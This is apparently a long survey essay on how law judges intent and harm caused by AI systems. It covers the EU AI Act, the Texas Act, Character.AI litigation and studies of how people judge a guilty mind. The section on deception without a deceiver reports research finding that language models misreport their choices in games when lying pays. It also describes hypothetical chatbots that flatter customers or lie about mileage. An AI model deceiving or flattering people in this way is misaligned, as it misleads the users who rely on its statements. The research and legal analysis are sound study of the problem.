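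However, inferring the makers' intent from the system's goals is only as reliable as the training that produced those goals. The trainers of the first CoinRun agent rewarded it for getting the coin, and it learned to run to the end of the level. A court that inferred the trainers' intent from the agent's behaviour would have been wrong. Logs are evidence of what a developer could have found out, which may be enough for negligence, but a developer who never opened them did not know what they contained. Mukherjee and Chang treat the contents as "constructive knowledge", meaning knowledge that the law assigns to someone who ought to have had it. Constructive knowledge cannot support a charge that requires actual knowledge, unless the developer suspected what the logs contained and avoided looking.

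The most ambitious proposal is to give AI agents legal duties of their own. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that the law should require developers to design agents that refuse to break it, even when the people they work for tell them to. They are most concerned about governments using AI agents, because an obedient agent might carry out an unlawful order that a human official might refuse. Making the agent's owner liable would be a weak safeguard in such cases, since legal immunities often protect the state and its employees from lawsuits. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that current models can already read statutes and reason about them with some reliability, so programmers would not need to translate each law into code, which earlier writers had assumed was necessary. They add that leading developers already instruct their agents to obey the law.

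An agent with such duties would need a way to assess its own intent, because much of the law forbids an act only if the actor has a certain state of mind. For example, a trading agent could not obey the ban on spoofing just by never cancelling an order, because honest traders cancel orders too. It would have to check whether it was placing an order only to move the price. Ashton's definitions suit this purpose because they also apply before the agent acts, when it can still reject a plan. Using them this way seems more promising than using them at trial, since the designers can choose a definition in advance and test whether the agent follows it.

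### Is this treating machines as people?

One objection to this view is that it mistakes a calculation for a mind. *Mind the Gap*, a 2026 paper on regulating AI agents, criticises the European Data Protection Supervisor for warning that such agents might "autonomously determine new uses for personal data". According to the paper, a language model predicts fragments of text rather than deliberating, and it could find new uses for data outside its programmed objective only if the developer had failed to restrict its access. On this account, regulators who think of the model as a reasoning employee will supervise its "judgement calls" when they should be checking its permissions.

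The practical advice is sound, because an agent with no access to a database cannot misuse it, whatever its intent. But a system can both predict text and pursue a goal, just as a crow is made of cells and can also make hooks. Gervais and Nay borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the "intentional stance", which means predicting a thing's behavior from its goals because a description of its mechanism would be too complicated to use. Someone who wants to know what GPT-4 will do after the user says "monkey" learns more from its assigned goal than from its parameters. The claim that a system cannot go beyond its programmed objective is also too strong, as the CoinRun agent showed.

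A milder form of the objection, which is harder to answer, is that words such as "intends" and "deceives" carry associations that the evidence may not support. *Lessons from a Chimp* accepts that these words can sometimes be part of a reasonable description, but asks researchers to be careful where experiments have not established what the words imply. Ward and colleagues respond by giving "intends" an exact meaning that anyone can test. That works among researchers, but jurors who heard an expert testify that a program "intended" a death would probably understand something closer to the ordinary meaning, even if the expert's report defined the word.

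Other critics worry that if courts find software had an intent of its own, its makers may argue that the software is to blame. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. Mukherjee and Chang describe the opposition to this idea, including from the EU's own advisory bodies. An artificial person with no money cannot compensate anyone, and nobody can send it to prison, so it would mainly protect the companies that made it.

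Gervais and Nay agree that AI systems should not be legal persons, but reply that finding intent in a system's conduct does not make the system one. The system acquires no rights or liabilities, and its developers and users remain responsible. They think the greater danger comes from ignoring the system's behaviour, because each person involved can then use the system's autonomy as an excuse.

That is a reasonable answer in civil law, where employers are regularly liable for their employees' intentional wrongs. It does not help in the criminal case against the company whose software deceived investors. Gervais and Nay reject the idea that a machine can have a guilty mind, and would ask whether the people who released it were reckless. If they were not, the company is not guilty, however skilfully its software deceived people. Parliament could close this gap by treating the software's functional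 intent as the company's own. But a company that had tested its software thoroughly would then be guilty of a crime of intent even though nobody in it had been dishonest. For that company, the offence would amount to strict liability.

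## The view that harm should be judged without proof of intent

If nobody at a company knew that its software was misleading investors, a court could still judge the company without proof of intent. It could consider whether the company took reasonable care to prevent the deception, or only whether the deception caused harm. Ayres and Balkin defend a version of this approach that relies mostly on reasonable care. European lawmakers have adopted other versions, Texas has rejected them, and some researchers have dropped intent from their definitions of AI deception.

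### Risky agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin note that liability in free speech, copyright and criminal law often depends on intention. They think current AI programs do not have intentions the way people do, so a business might escape liability by replacing an employee with a program. Their main principle is that replacing a person with software should not reduce the care anyone owes. California applies a similar principle by barring defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy.

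They compare the program to a legal agent acting for a principal. This gives three ways in which a person could be liable:

- for what the program does on their behalf, as an employer is for an employee's wrongs
- for carelessness in designing, training or supervising it
- for offering it to others when a reasonable person would know that it might cause harm.

When an actor's intention is missing or unknown, courts can attribute an intention to it or compare its conduct with that of a reasonable person. Ayres and Balkin want courts to do both. First, courts should presume that an AI program intended the reasonably foreseeable results of its actions. Second, where a rule would require proof that a human acted with purpose, knowledge or recklessness, the people who design, maintain and use the program should owe reasonable care. Some rules already set a higher standard, such as a financial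 adviser's duty to put clients first, and using software would not lower it.

The presumption goes further than the rule Ayres and Balkin cite for it. That rule, from the Restatement section behind the lawn-chair case, covers only consequences that the actor *knows* are substantially certain. The presumption also covers foreseeable consequences, which can be unlikely and may never have occurred to the actor. It is closer to the test that the House of Lords applied to Jim Smith, which Parliament abolished because it ignored what the defendant was thinking. Ayres and Balkin could reply that this objection doesn't apply to a program, because a program has no thoughts.

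It is also unclear how presuming intent fits with a test of reasonable care. Suppose that the company had tested its investor software thoroughly. It would still be liable if a court presumed that the software meant to deceive and treated it like an employee, but not if the test were reasonable care. Ayres and Balkin would presume intent only "where necessary", and they rely on reasonable care in both of their worked examples, so they would probably use that test here.

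A US Senate bill from December 2023, which Congress did not pass, would have replaced the scienter requirement for securities violations involving AI with a standard of reasonable care. People would have been liable unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violation. A company that never checked its software's statements to investors would have been liable if those statements were misleading.

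Ayres and Balkin work through two examples, defamation and copyright. American copyright law does not require intent for infringement, but a court can award up to $150,000 per work if the infringement was "willful". Ayres and Balkin think a language model's infringement cannot be willful. Developers often rely on fair use, a defence that permits some unlicensed copying. Ayres and Balkin would allow that defence only to developers who take reasonable steps to reduce copying. These might include filters that stop a model reproducing long passages from its training data, and a procedure for removing material when its owner complains. A court would then judge the developer's precautions as a whole, without having to decide whether each output infringed copyright.

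Gervais and Nay call the claim that machines cannot have intentions "metaphysical denial", and say that people who make it underestimate how often courts find intent without looking into anyone's mind. This criticism is only partly fair to Ayres and Balkin, whose presumption would also find intent that way. Both pairs agree that people should bear the responsibility, but they disagree about the evidence. Gervais and Nay would have a court examine how persistently and independently the system behaved, while Ayres and Balkin would presume its intent from the foreseeable result.

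### Whose freedom is at stake?

Ayres and Balkin accept that rules about what a person actually thought protect human liberty, including the freedom to criticise the powerful. But in discussing defamation, they argue that a program cannot be frightened into silence. A program also has no personal or political liberty to lose, so they conclude that it has no interest that outweighs the harm it does to others.

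The argument is strongest when the software is doing routine business, such as answering investors. It is weaker when a person is using the software to speak, because that person's freedom of speech is at risk. Ayres and Balkin would apply the ordinary rules of defamation to someone who publishes a model's output, but would add a duty to take reasonable steps to check it. Under the ordinary rules, a blogger who repeats a friend's false story about a senator is liable only if he knew it was false or seriously doubted it. If the story came from a chatbot, he would apparently be at fault for not checking it.

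### The "objective, or the effect"

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans several practices outright, including some kinds of manipulation. The ban on manipulation has four conditions:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the European market, brings it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques.
3. The techniques have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. This means that they appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
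4. That decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* treat the word "purposefully" as a description of the technique. A technique qualifies if its design or objective aim is to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice, even if no human wanted the system to use it. A system may pick up manipulation from its training data, or learn that manipulation gets better ratings from the people who assess its answers. The Commission concludes that a company's intent to distort behaviour is "a sufficient, but not a necessary, condition". It adds that the objective can belong to the system itself. This is close to functional intent, but a regulator would not have to prove that either, because the effect is enough.

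In one of the Commission's examples, a provider builds a chatbot to help people live healthily, but the chatbot exploits some users' vulnerabilities and encourages them to exercise hard without rest or water. If the provider could reasonably expect some of them to follow the advice and suffer a heart attack, and took no suitable precautions, the ban applies even though the provider never wanted to cause such harm.

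The Commission's reading centers on the provider's precautions and what the provider could have foreseen, so the ban resembles negligence more than strict liability. The Commission also says the ban may not cover a system that only "hallucinates", meaning it produces false information nobody intended. This is more likely if the provider has warned users and built in safeguards, and if the system is not meant for sensitive areas such as health, education or elections.

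The bans have applied since February 2025. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the Commission says the bans should be read narrowly for that reason. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, points out in *Prohibited practices* that the Commission's guidelines are not binding. A company facing a large fine could therefore still ask a court to give the word "purposefully" its ordinary meaning.

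Compensation is a matter for national law and the EU's new Product Liability Directive, not Article 5. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for death, injury or property damage caused by a defect, even if it was not at fault. The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer normally has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, so it would not help the misled investors. The Commission also proposed a separate directive on AI liability, which would have made causation easier to prove, but withdrew it.

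### Texas chooses intent

Texas considered judging AI discrimination by its effects but chose to require intent. An early draft, the *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential "treatment or impact". The law that took effect on 1 January 2026, the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, prohibits developing or deploying an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate". Under this law, a disparate impact, meaning a worse result for a protected group, is not enough by itself to prove that intent. The law's ban on manipulation applies only to developing or deploying a system in a manner that "intentionally aims" to encourage self-harm, violence or crime.

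Only the state's attorney general can enforce these rules, and a company has 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can sue. The penalty for a violation that cannot be corrected is between $80,000 and $200,000. A company also has a defence if it discovers the violation through its own testing.

Suppose the well-being chatbot persuades a user to exercise dangerously and he has a heart attack. The table is based on the assumptions that such exercise counts as self-harm under Texas law and that the advice makes the chatbot defective under the European directive.

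| What happened at the company | Texas Act | EU ban on manipulation | EU Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| It designed the chatbot to encourage dangerous exercise | Liable | Ban applies | Liable |
| It noticed the advice and left the chatbot running | Doubtful, because the company knew of the harm but may not have aimed at it | Ban applies | Liable |
| It never tested for dangerous advice | Not liable | Ban applies if the company could have foreseen the harm | Liable |
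| It tested thoroughly and added strong safeguards, which failed | Not liable | Ban probably does not apply | Liable, unless nobody could have discovered the defect |

The second row shows the main weakness of the Texas rule. A company that knows its chatbot is hurting people can say it aimed only at profit, much like a man who bombs an aircraft to collect the insurance on his cargo. American criminal law would usually treat the bomber's knowledge that people will die as seriously as a purpose to kill them, but the Texas Act requires that the harm be the aim.

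### An older version of the same choice

This choice arose in American employment law long before AI. Before 1965, the Duke Power Company employed Black workers at its Dan River plant in North Carolina only in the labour department, where the highest-paid job paid less than the lowest-paid job in any other department. The company already required a high-school diploma for the better jobs, and it added two aptitude tests on the day in 1965 when the Civil Rights Act began to prohibit such segregation. In North Carolina at the time, 34% of white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men.

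The lower courts found that Duke Power had not adopted these requirements in order to discriminate. In Griggs v. Duke Power (1971), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against the company anyway. Chief Justice Burger wrote that Congress had aimed the law at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation". An employer could keep a requirement that excluded more Black applicants only if it was related to the job. Duke Power could not show this, and white employees without diplomas were already doing the better jobs satisfactorily.

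Five years later, in Washington v. Davis, the Court refused to apply the same rule to the Constitution. Black applicants to the Washington, D.C. police had failed a written test far more often than white applicants, but the Court held that a constitutional claim of discrimination requires a discriminatory purpose. A test can therefore be constitutional and still violate a statute.

Griggs suits hiring software because applicants do not have to prove a motive. A program that learns from a company's past decisions may reject more women without anyone having intended it. The Texas Act does not remove the applicants' federal claim, but federal enforcement has become less certain. Fisher Phillips' *Texas Two Step State Lawmakers Grapple With AI Regulation* (2025), an article by an employment law firm, notes that Texas's approach matched a Justice Department directive to narrow the use of disparate-impact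 theories.

### A chatbot's design as a defect

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months in intense conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, which had rehired the founders. Most of her claims did not require proof that anyone wanted to harm him.

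In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the case continue, deciding only whether the allegations, if true, could support the claims. The company argued that its app was a service, so strict product liability did not apply. American courts generally do not treat ideas or words as products, but a Florida court had treated Lyft's app as one when someone hit by a Lyft driver alleged that the app's design had distracted the driver. Judge Conway reasoned similarly, treating Character.AI as a product where the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from the ideas expressed in it.

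The alleged defects included failing to check users' ages, giving users no way to exclude indecent content, and making the characters imitate human habits such as stuttering. She also held that the defendants owed a duty of care because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that they could control.

An age check is clearly part of the design, but design is harder to distinguish from ideas in the conversations. When a character says "Uhm" to seem human, the hesitation is both a design choice and part of what the character says. At trial, the court would have had to separate the two.

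State of mind still mattered to some of the claims. To show that Google had aided the wrong, Garcia needed to prove actual knowledge, and the judge accepted that the alleged internal reports on the dangers of Google's earlier model could support this. Another claim relied on a Florida crime that requires a person to "intentionally" simulate sexual activity online. The judge let that claim continue without considering whose intention lay behind the chatbot's messages. She dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress because the alleged conduct was not outrageous enough under Florida law and was directed at Sewell rather than his mother, not because intent was lacking.

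The defendants also argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected the chatbot's words, because users have a right to receive them. Judge Conway was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the words were speech. She relied on a question Justice Barrett raised in an earlier case about whether any human has made an expressive choice when a company leaves decisions about content to an AI system. The absence of a human author, which helps the company in a fraud or defamation case, weakened its defence here. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by the free-speech organisation FIRE, calls her analysis cursory and says that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades.

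No higher court settled the question. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Character.AI and Google had agreed in principle to settle several families' lawsuits, on undisclosed terms and with no admission of liability in the court filings. The court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). No jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused Sewell's death. Gervais and Nay correctly cite the ruling as evidence that courts can deal with artificial agency without debating machine consciousness, but it is a weak precedent.

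### Deception without a deceiver

Biologists have long used definitions of deception that leave out intent. For example, birds avoid the harmless hoverfly because it has the stripes of a wasp, although the fly does not intend to fool them. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, borrow this approach because researchers disagree about whether language models have intentions. They call an output deceptive if it contradicts information the model has and misleading a trusting recipient would help the model carry out its instructions.

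Researchers tested 18 models in simple games for points. In one game, the model chose A or B and sent the other player a message about its choice before that player chose. Because the players' interests conflicted, a false message could win points. In a comparison game, the other player had already chosen, so lying was useless. Each model played each version 144 times, and nobody told it to lie. Every model misreported its choice in at least some conditions, and the models were generally more likely to do so when it could help them. The models included GPT-3.5 Turbo and the Claude 3 family, which are now old.

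Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, give a more formal definition. A signal from a system is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

1. The recipient acts in a way that benefits the system, or could.
2. The action is reasonable given what the recipient believes.
3. That belief differs from what the system itself believes.

To separate deception from error, they add three signs of strategy: the false signal becomes more likely when it is more useful, it recurs in similar situations, and it changes what the recipient does.

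The car dealer's chatbot is a test case for both definitions. Suppose first that it has no record of a car's mileage and makes up the figure of 40,000. The customer buys the car, so the first two conditions hold. It is unclear whether the third holds, because the chatbot may have no belief about the mileage. Lord Herschell's test for deceit raises the same difficulty. The signs of strategy give a clearer answer. A chatbot that is only guessing will sometimes guess too high and lose a sale, so its false figures do not depend on what would be useful. The made-up figure is therefore an error, though it would start to look like deception if the guesses were always low enough to sell the car.

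Next, suppose a customer calls an overpriced car a bargain, and the chatbot agrees, although it has a price guide showing otherwise. Chen and colleagues count this flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, as deception. A system may have learned that agreeing with people earns better ratings. Under Taylor and Bergen's definition, whether the flattery is deceptive depends on the chatbot's instructions. It is deceptive if the dealer told the chatbot to sell cars, because it helps with that goal. If he told it to give accurate advice on prices, the flattery doesn't help and so isn't deceptive, although the customer is equally misled.

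Finally, the chatbot has the true mileage, 90,000, but says 40,000 whenever a customer hesitates. It gives the true figure to customers who have already decided to buy. Both definitions count this as deception.

The comparison between hesitant and committed customers closely resembles Ward and colleagues' test for intent, which guarantees a result and checks whether the system still acts to bring it about. Chen and colleagues also refer to what the system believes. These definitions avoid claims about consciousness but keep much of what functional intent was meant to capture. A definition based purely on effects would also have to count the made-up mileage as deception, as American consumer law does.

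### Mistakes, deterrence and blame

A customer who is given a made-up mileage loses as much money as one who is told a strategic lie, so treating the two cases alike is reasonable if the only question is compensation. It is a mistake if the aim is to fix the chatbot because, as Chen and colleagues point out, errors require better data and calibration, while deception requires tests designed to expose it.

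The EU ban is open to a related criticism, because the Commission is more willing to excuse a false answer if the provider gave warnings and the system was not meant for health or education. Those facts show how careful the provider was and how much harm it risked, but they do not make the answer any less of a mistake. It would be clearer to call such cases careless and reserve "deceptive" for systems whose false statements depend on what the system gains by making them.

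Rules based on effects may also discourage useful products. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, suggests that plaintiffs' lawyers might "overrun and extinguish the AI industry", though he thinks early wins like Garcia's may also come to nothing. The risk is real for products like medical chatbots, which help many people but will sometimes be wrong. Ayres and Balkin reply that a standard of reasonable care can adapt to new technology, and a company that meets it does not have to pay for every error. Their argument does not apply to the Product Liability Directive, under which a careful manufacturer can still be liable. The argument for strict liability is that the manufacturer can spread the cost across all its customers, while an injured user cannot.

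A rule based on intent can reward companies for not testing their systems. Texas reduces this problem with a defence for companies that find violations through testing. Under a standard of reasonable care, failing to test can itself be a breach, which gives companies a more direct reason to test.

The most serious objection is that judging harm without proof of intent treats a company that designed its chatbot to hurt people as no more blameworthy than one whose safeguards failed. Legislators have often dealt with this by making intent affect the penalty. Under American copyright law, innocent infringers are liable, but wilful ones can be made to pay far more. Workers who prove disparate impact under the Civil Rights Act can obtain back pay and an order to change the practice, but compensatory and punitive damages are available only for intentional discrimination. Under the EU's AI Act, authorities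 setting a fine must consider whether the infringement was intentional or negligent.

Judging harm without proof of intent works less well for crimes, because a conviction is a form of condemnation whatever the sentence. Gervais and Nay suggest a compromise based on endangerment offences. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person who recklessly puts someone else in danger of death or serious injury commits a crime even if nobody is hurt. Legislators could create a similar offence of releasing an inadequately controlled AI system into a high-risk setting. Gervais and Nay warn that a broad offence could discourage innovation, and they would keep criminal law as a last resort.

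If the offence covered financial markets, prosecutors of the company that misled its investors would have to show that its managers knew of a substantial risk that the software would lie and released it without adequate controls, but not that anyone knew about a particular lie. Managers who never thought about the risk would still not be guilty, though the company could face civil claims or a regulator's fine.

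## How accurately people judge each other's intent

Any rule that depends on intent needs someone who can recognise it, whether in a person, a company or a machine. Researchers have tested how well people do this, mostly by giving them very short stories and asking what the character meant or knew. People can easily tell purpose from accident, but they often confuse knowledge with recklessness.

### Sorting the Model Penal Code's levels

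Shen, Hoffman and colleagues (2011), in *Sorting Guilty Minds*, ran the first large test of the Code's four levels of fault, with 1,326 American adults online. They wrote 30 stories about a man called John who causes harm, and gave each story five versions that differed only in his state of mind. In one story, John drops wooden planks on a bike trail and two cyclists crash. In the reckless version, he leaves the planks there to start his carpentry, although he is aware of a substantial risk that someone will hit them. In the other four versions, he wants the harm, is practically certain of it, carelessly overlooks it, or causes it despite taking every care. Nine criminal law professors sorted the stories by state of mind and agreed with the intended answers 84% of the time.

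A group of 201 participants then did the same sorting with the definitions in front of them. Each person read only one version of each story. The figures below are percentages of answers, and random guessing would give about 20% in every column. Ginther, Shen and colleagues (2014), in *The Language of Mens Rea*, set out the full results:

| John's state of mind in the story | Chose purpose | Chose knowledge | Chose recklessness | Chose negligence | Chose blameless |
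|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | **78** | 14 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Knowledge | 9 | **50** | 30 | 10 | 2 |
| Recklessness | 5 | 42 | **40** | 12 | 1 |
| Negligence | 2 | 5 | 31 | **48** | 15 |
| Blameless | 0 | 1 | 3 | 8 | **88** |

People called the reckless John "knowing" slightly more often than they called him reckless. In the bombing example, the knowing man is practically certain that the passengers will die, while the reckless man knows only that the flight may be late. Still, in 87% of answers about the reckless John, people recognised that he was aware of some danger. The results for negligence are more worrying for a defendant who noticed nothing, because in 38% of answers about the negligent John, people wrongly judged that he was aware of the danger.

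Other participants rated how much John should be punished, from 0 to 9. Without seeing any definitions, they punished purpose most, then negligence, then blameless accidents, as the Code would. But they treated knowledge and recklessness alike. The ratings for the two differed significantly in only six of the 30 stories, and in one of those the reckless John got the harsher rating. Showing people the definitions made no real difference, and even those who were good at sorting did not clearly punish the two differently.

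Earlier studies had disagreed. In a 1992 study, the only distinction that 46 University of Washington students could reliably make was between intent and negligence. Paul Robinson and John Darley later found that people punish largely in line with the Code, but their participants read every version of a story side by side, which made the differences obvious. Shen's design is more realistic because a juror hears about only one defendant.

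### How much the wording matters

The definitions might have been the problem, so Ginther and colleagues revised them and tested the new versions on 1,613 new participants. They removed "consciously disregards" from the definition of recklessness and simplified the rest. Accuracy rose from 40% to 47% for recklessness and from 48% to 63% for negligence, but fell from 88% to 78% for blameless accidents.

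Changing the stories helped more. When John "realizes it is very likely" that someone will be hurt but acts anyway, 42% of answers called him reckless. When he "realizes there is some risk", 70% did. Across all the new phrases describing recklessness, the figure was 59%. Some of this improvement probably came from easier cases rather than better understanding, because a harm that is "very likely" is close to one that is "practically certain", and the Code does not give a probability for either.

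The revised definitions helped people sort the mental states more accurately but did not change the punishments they chose. The average punishment rating was 5.7 for purpose, 4.9 for knowledge, 4.8 for recklessness and 3.4 for negligence. Ginther and colleagues conclude that people can learn to distinguish knowledge from recklessness but do not think the difference matters much morally. That view is defensible, since John never had a good reason for taking the risk, and the Law Commission once proposed treating killers who "couldn't care less" as murderers too.

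The difference matters much more in American homicide law. Morris Hoffman, a Denver trial judge who worked on both studies, points out that in Colorado a knowing killing meant mandatory prison for up to 48 years, while a reckless one could end in probation. The Code treats extreme recklessness as murder, but in his experience Colorado judges rarely explained that category to jurors.

People's judgments of intent also depend on which levels of fault they have been told about. *Contrasting Guilty Minds* (Mott and Solomon, 2026) reports five studies from 2017 in which members of the public acted as jurors. They were less likely to say that someone caused harm "knowingly" if they could say "recklessly" instead. This happened with or without legal definitions, and even when the instructions mentioned recklessness but gave no way to choose it. Mentioning negligence likewise made people less willing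 to say "recklessly". Two juries could therefore disagree about whether the same defendant acted knowingly because only one of them had been told about recklessness.

All these experiments concern knowledge of a result, such as an injury, but many cases depend on knowledge of a fact, such as whether a car contains drugs or whether bomb casings still belong to the Air Force. *Decoding Guilty Minds*, a 2018 article reporting six exploratory studies, found that people apply the Code's levels to facts largely as its drafters assumed. But participants tended to think recklessness was enough for punishment where legislators and courts usually require knowledge. Jurors who share that view would understand the rule in *Morissette* but might not agree with it.

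Knowing and reckless states of mind may still differ in the person who has them. *Detecting Mens Rea in the Brain*, by Jones, Montague and Yaffe, describes a brain-imaging experiment in which an algorithm could tell the two apart. This suggests that the Code's drafters did not invent the distinction, but it doesn't help jurors, who have no scan of the defendant's brain from the time of the crime.

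### When a side effect is harmful

People also judge intent partly by whether they approve of the result. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, gave 78 people in a Manhattan park a story about a company chairman. A vice-president tells him that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment or, in the version half the participants read, help it. In both versions, the chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about the environment and only wants to make money, and the programme goes ahead.

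Of those who read about the harm, 82% said he had harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of the others said he had helped it intentionally. Knobe repeated the experiment on 42 people, using a story about a lieutenant who orders soldiers up a hill and cares only about capturing it. When the order put the soldiers in the line of fire, 77% said he had put them there intentionally, but when it took them out of the line of fire, only 30% said he had done that intentionally. Across both experiments, people rated the blame the man deserved for the harm at an average of 4.8 out of 6, and the praise he deserved for the help at only 1.4.

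Philosophers disagree about whether this is a mistake. Some think the wish to blame someone distorts people's view of what he was doing. Others think the ordinary idea of acting intentionally has a moral element, so people are using the word correctly. Courts are concerned with the harmful case, where most people treat knowledge of the side effect as enough for intent. English law comes close to the same view if the harm is virtually certain. Under the Code, the chairman would have acted knowingly but not purposely.

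Some people attribute intent much more broadly than either. Ginther and colleagues describe a 2012 study by Mueller, Solan and Darley about an employer whose worker is electrocuted during an emergency repair. Even when the employer thought there was only a 3% chance of injury, 35% of participants said he had acted intentionally. No legal system described so far would find intent based on that risk alone.

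### Testing judges and law students

French judges and lawyers showed this effect despite their legal training. Professional judges decide nearly all criminal trials in France, and in *Mens rea ascription, expertise and outcome effects*, Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde gave 36 of them both versions of the chairman story. The judges had almost 17 years' experience on average. 86% said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, and only 11% said that he helped it intentionally. The effect was at least as strong as among Knobe's park visitors. It was weaker among 59 French lawyers, for whom the figures were 59% and 21%.

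In a second experiment, 32 other judges considered a story about a mayor who cares only about traffic and approves a new road. In one version, the construction temporarily disturbs some animals, and in the other it kills them. On a scale from 1 to 7, the judges' average agreement that the mayor had intentionally harmed the environment was 3.33 when the animals recovered and 5.18 when they died.

This result is harder to defend than the first. Although a legal system can treat foreseeing a harm as enough for intent, it can hardly make intent depend on how bad the harm was. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde point out that whether someone broke a vase intentionally would then depend partly on the vase's value.

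A simpler explanation is that some judges may have thought that briefly disturbing a few animals was not harm, in which case the mayor could not have harmed anything intentionally. Prochownik, Krebs and colleagues tested this explanation in Germany in *Not as Bad as Painted?* (2020). Among 80 law students, the average rating was 4.20 for the milder version and 4.95 for the worse one. When the researchers left out five students who said that no harm had occurred, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Among 80 people without legal training, however, the difference remained large.

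They then wrote four new stories in which both versions were clearly harmful. In one, a doctor tests a drug that costs patients either 10% of their hearing or all of it. Neither 194 law students nor 200 other people judged the worse outcome to be significantly more intentional. This weakens the case against the judges but does not settle it, partly because the law students were not judges. Participants also rated the two levels of harm as only slightly different (5.4 and 5.7 out of 7 among the law students), so the difference may have been too small to reveal an effect.

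The character of the accused seems to influence judgments of intent more reliably than the severity of the outcome does. In *Are Bad People More Culpable?*, Strohmaier and Kneer ran five experiments with 1,446 participants about company directors whose decisions had a harmful side effect. People judged morally bad directors to have acted more intentionally, more knowingly and more recklessly than good ones, and legal professionals did the same. The severity of the outcome had only limited and inconsistent effects. An email that makes an executive look like a bad person might therefore hurt him at trial even if it reveals nothing about what he knew.

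Severity matters more when people decide how much to blame or punish someone. *Mental states* (Kupfer, 2026) describes research by Kneer and Machery that found two reasons. People infer that someone was more careless if the harm was severe, and they also punish severe harm more heavily even when they think the carelessness was the same. The law often allows heavier punishment for worse harm, since causing death is a graver offence than causing a bruise. But inferring carelessness from the severity of the harm is a mistake about the person's conduct, and it could count against a company on trial for negligence after an AI system has caused a disaster.

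### From short stories to real trials

None of these experiments measured how often juries are wrong about intent. In the sorting studies, "accuracy" means agreement with a label the researchers chose, and at a real trial nobody has a correct answer to compare with the verdict.

The story told participants what John was thinking, so in one important respect their task was easier than a juror's. Real jurors have to infer a defendant's thoughts from conduct and conflicting testimony, and then apply the legal definition. The experiments mostly tested whether people could apply the definition, so missing evidence does not fully explain their poor results for recklessness.

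In other ways a trial offers more help, because lawyers on both sides can explain why the difference between knowledge and recklessness matters and which facts bear on it. Jurors usually decide whether the prosecution has proved a particular level of fault, not which of five labels fits best, and a juror torn between knowledge and recklessness should not be sure the defendant acted knowingly. In most American cases the judge chooses the sentence, so the punishment ratings are better evidence of public opinion than of the sentences defendants receive.

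Jurors also have to decide together. If 12 people judged one of Shen's reckless stories, about five would start by calling it knowledge, five recklessness and two something else. Discussion might lead them to the legal definition, or the more confident group might win. The sorting studies didn't test this because every participant answered alone. Ginther and colleagues suggest studying it with mock juries and by interviewing real jurors after their verdicts.

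The same caution applies to the judges, who answered an unpaid online questionnaire about the everyday word "intentionally", without a statute, an evidence file or a duty to give reasons. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde accept that judges might answer differently if told to decide as they would in court. The German researchers told participants in their second experiment to imagine they were judges, which may be another reason severity had so little effect there.

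### Intent and blame in machines

People also attribute states of mind to machines. In *Can a Robot Lie?* (2021), Markus Kneer found that participants were willing to say a robot intended to deceive someone. They called its false statement a lie, and blamed the robot, about as readily as they did when the speaker was human.

In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), Michael Stuart and Kneer compared how 513 participants judged a human, a group such as a company, and a robot when each knowingly took a risk of serious harm. Participants attributed similar states of mind to all three and judged them similarly blameworthy. They were generally unwilling to say that the robot "knew" about the risk only in a figurative sense, though they had that option. Unusually, they blamed the robot less when the harm happened than when it did not. Stuart and Kneer suggest that people may have been reluctant to excuse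 the humans responsible.

These experiments used imagined robots and took place before ChatGPT existed, so people who now use chatbots every day might answer differently. They also show only what people are willing to say about a machine, not whether it has any intent.

*Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), by the same two researchers, reports the most important result for a trial. Its 347 participants read about an AI system that risked poisoning people by using a new fertiliser. The more sophisticated the system seemed, the more willing participants were to say that it knew about the risk, and the more they blamed it. The results also suggested that they shifted some of this blame away from the person using the system. Since a court cannot convict the system, a company on trial would have good reason to describe its software as sophisticated and independent, while the prosecutor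 would have good reason to describe it as a tool.

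## What can be known about an AI system's intent

A court would need evidence that an AI system knew about a risk, even if people readily say that it did. Researchers can change the system's circumstances to see whether its behaviour changes, read the reasoning it writes before it acts, or measure what happens inside it. A safety test that went wrong in July 2026 shows how much such evidence can establish.

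### The test that reached real people

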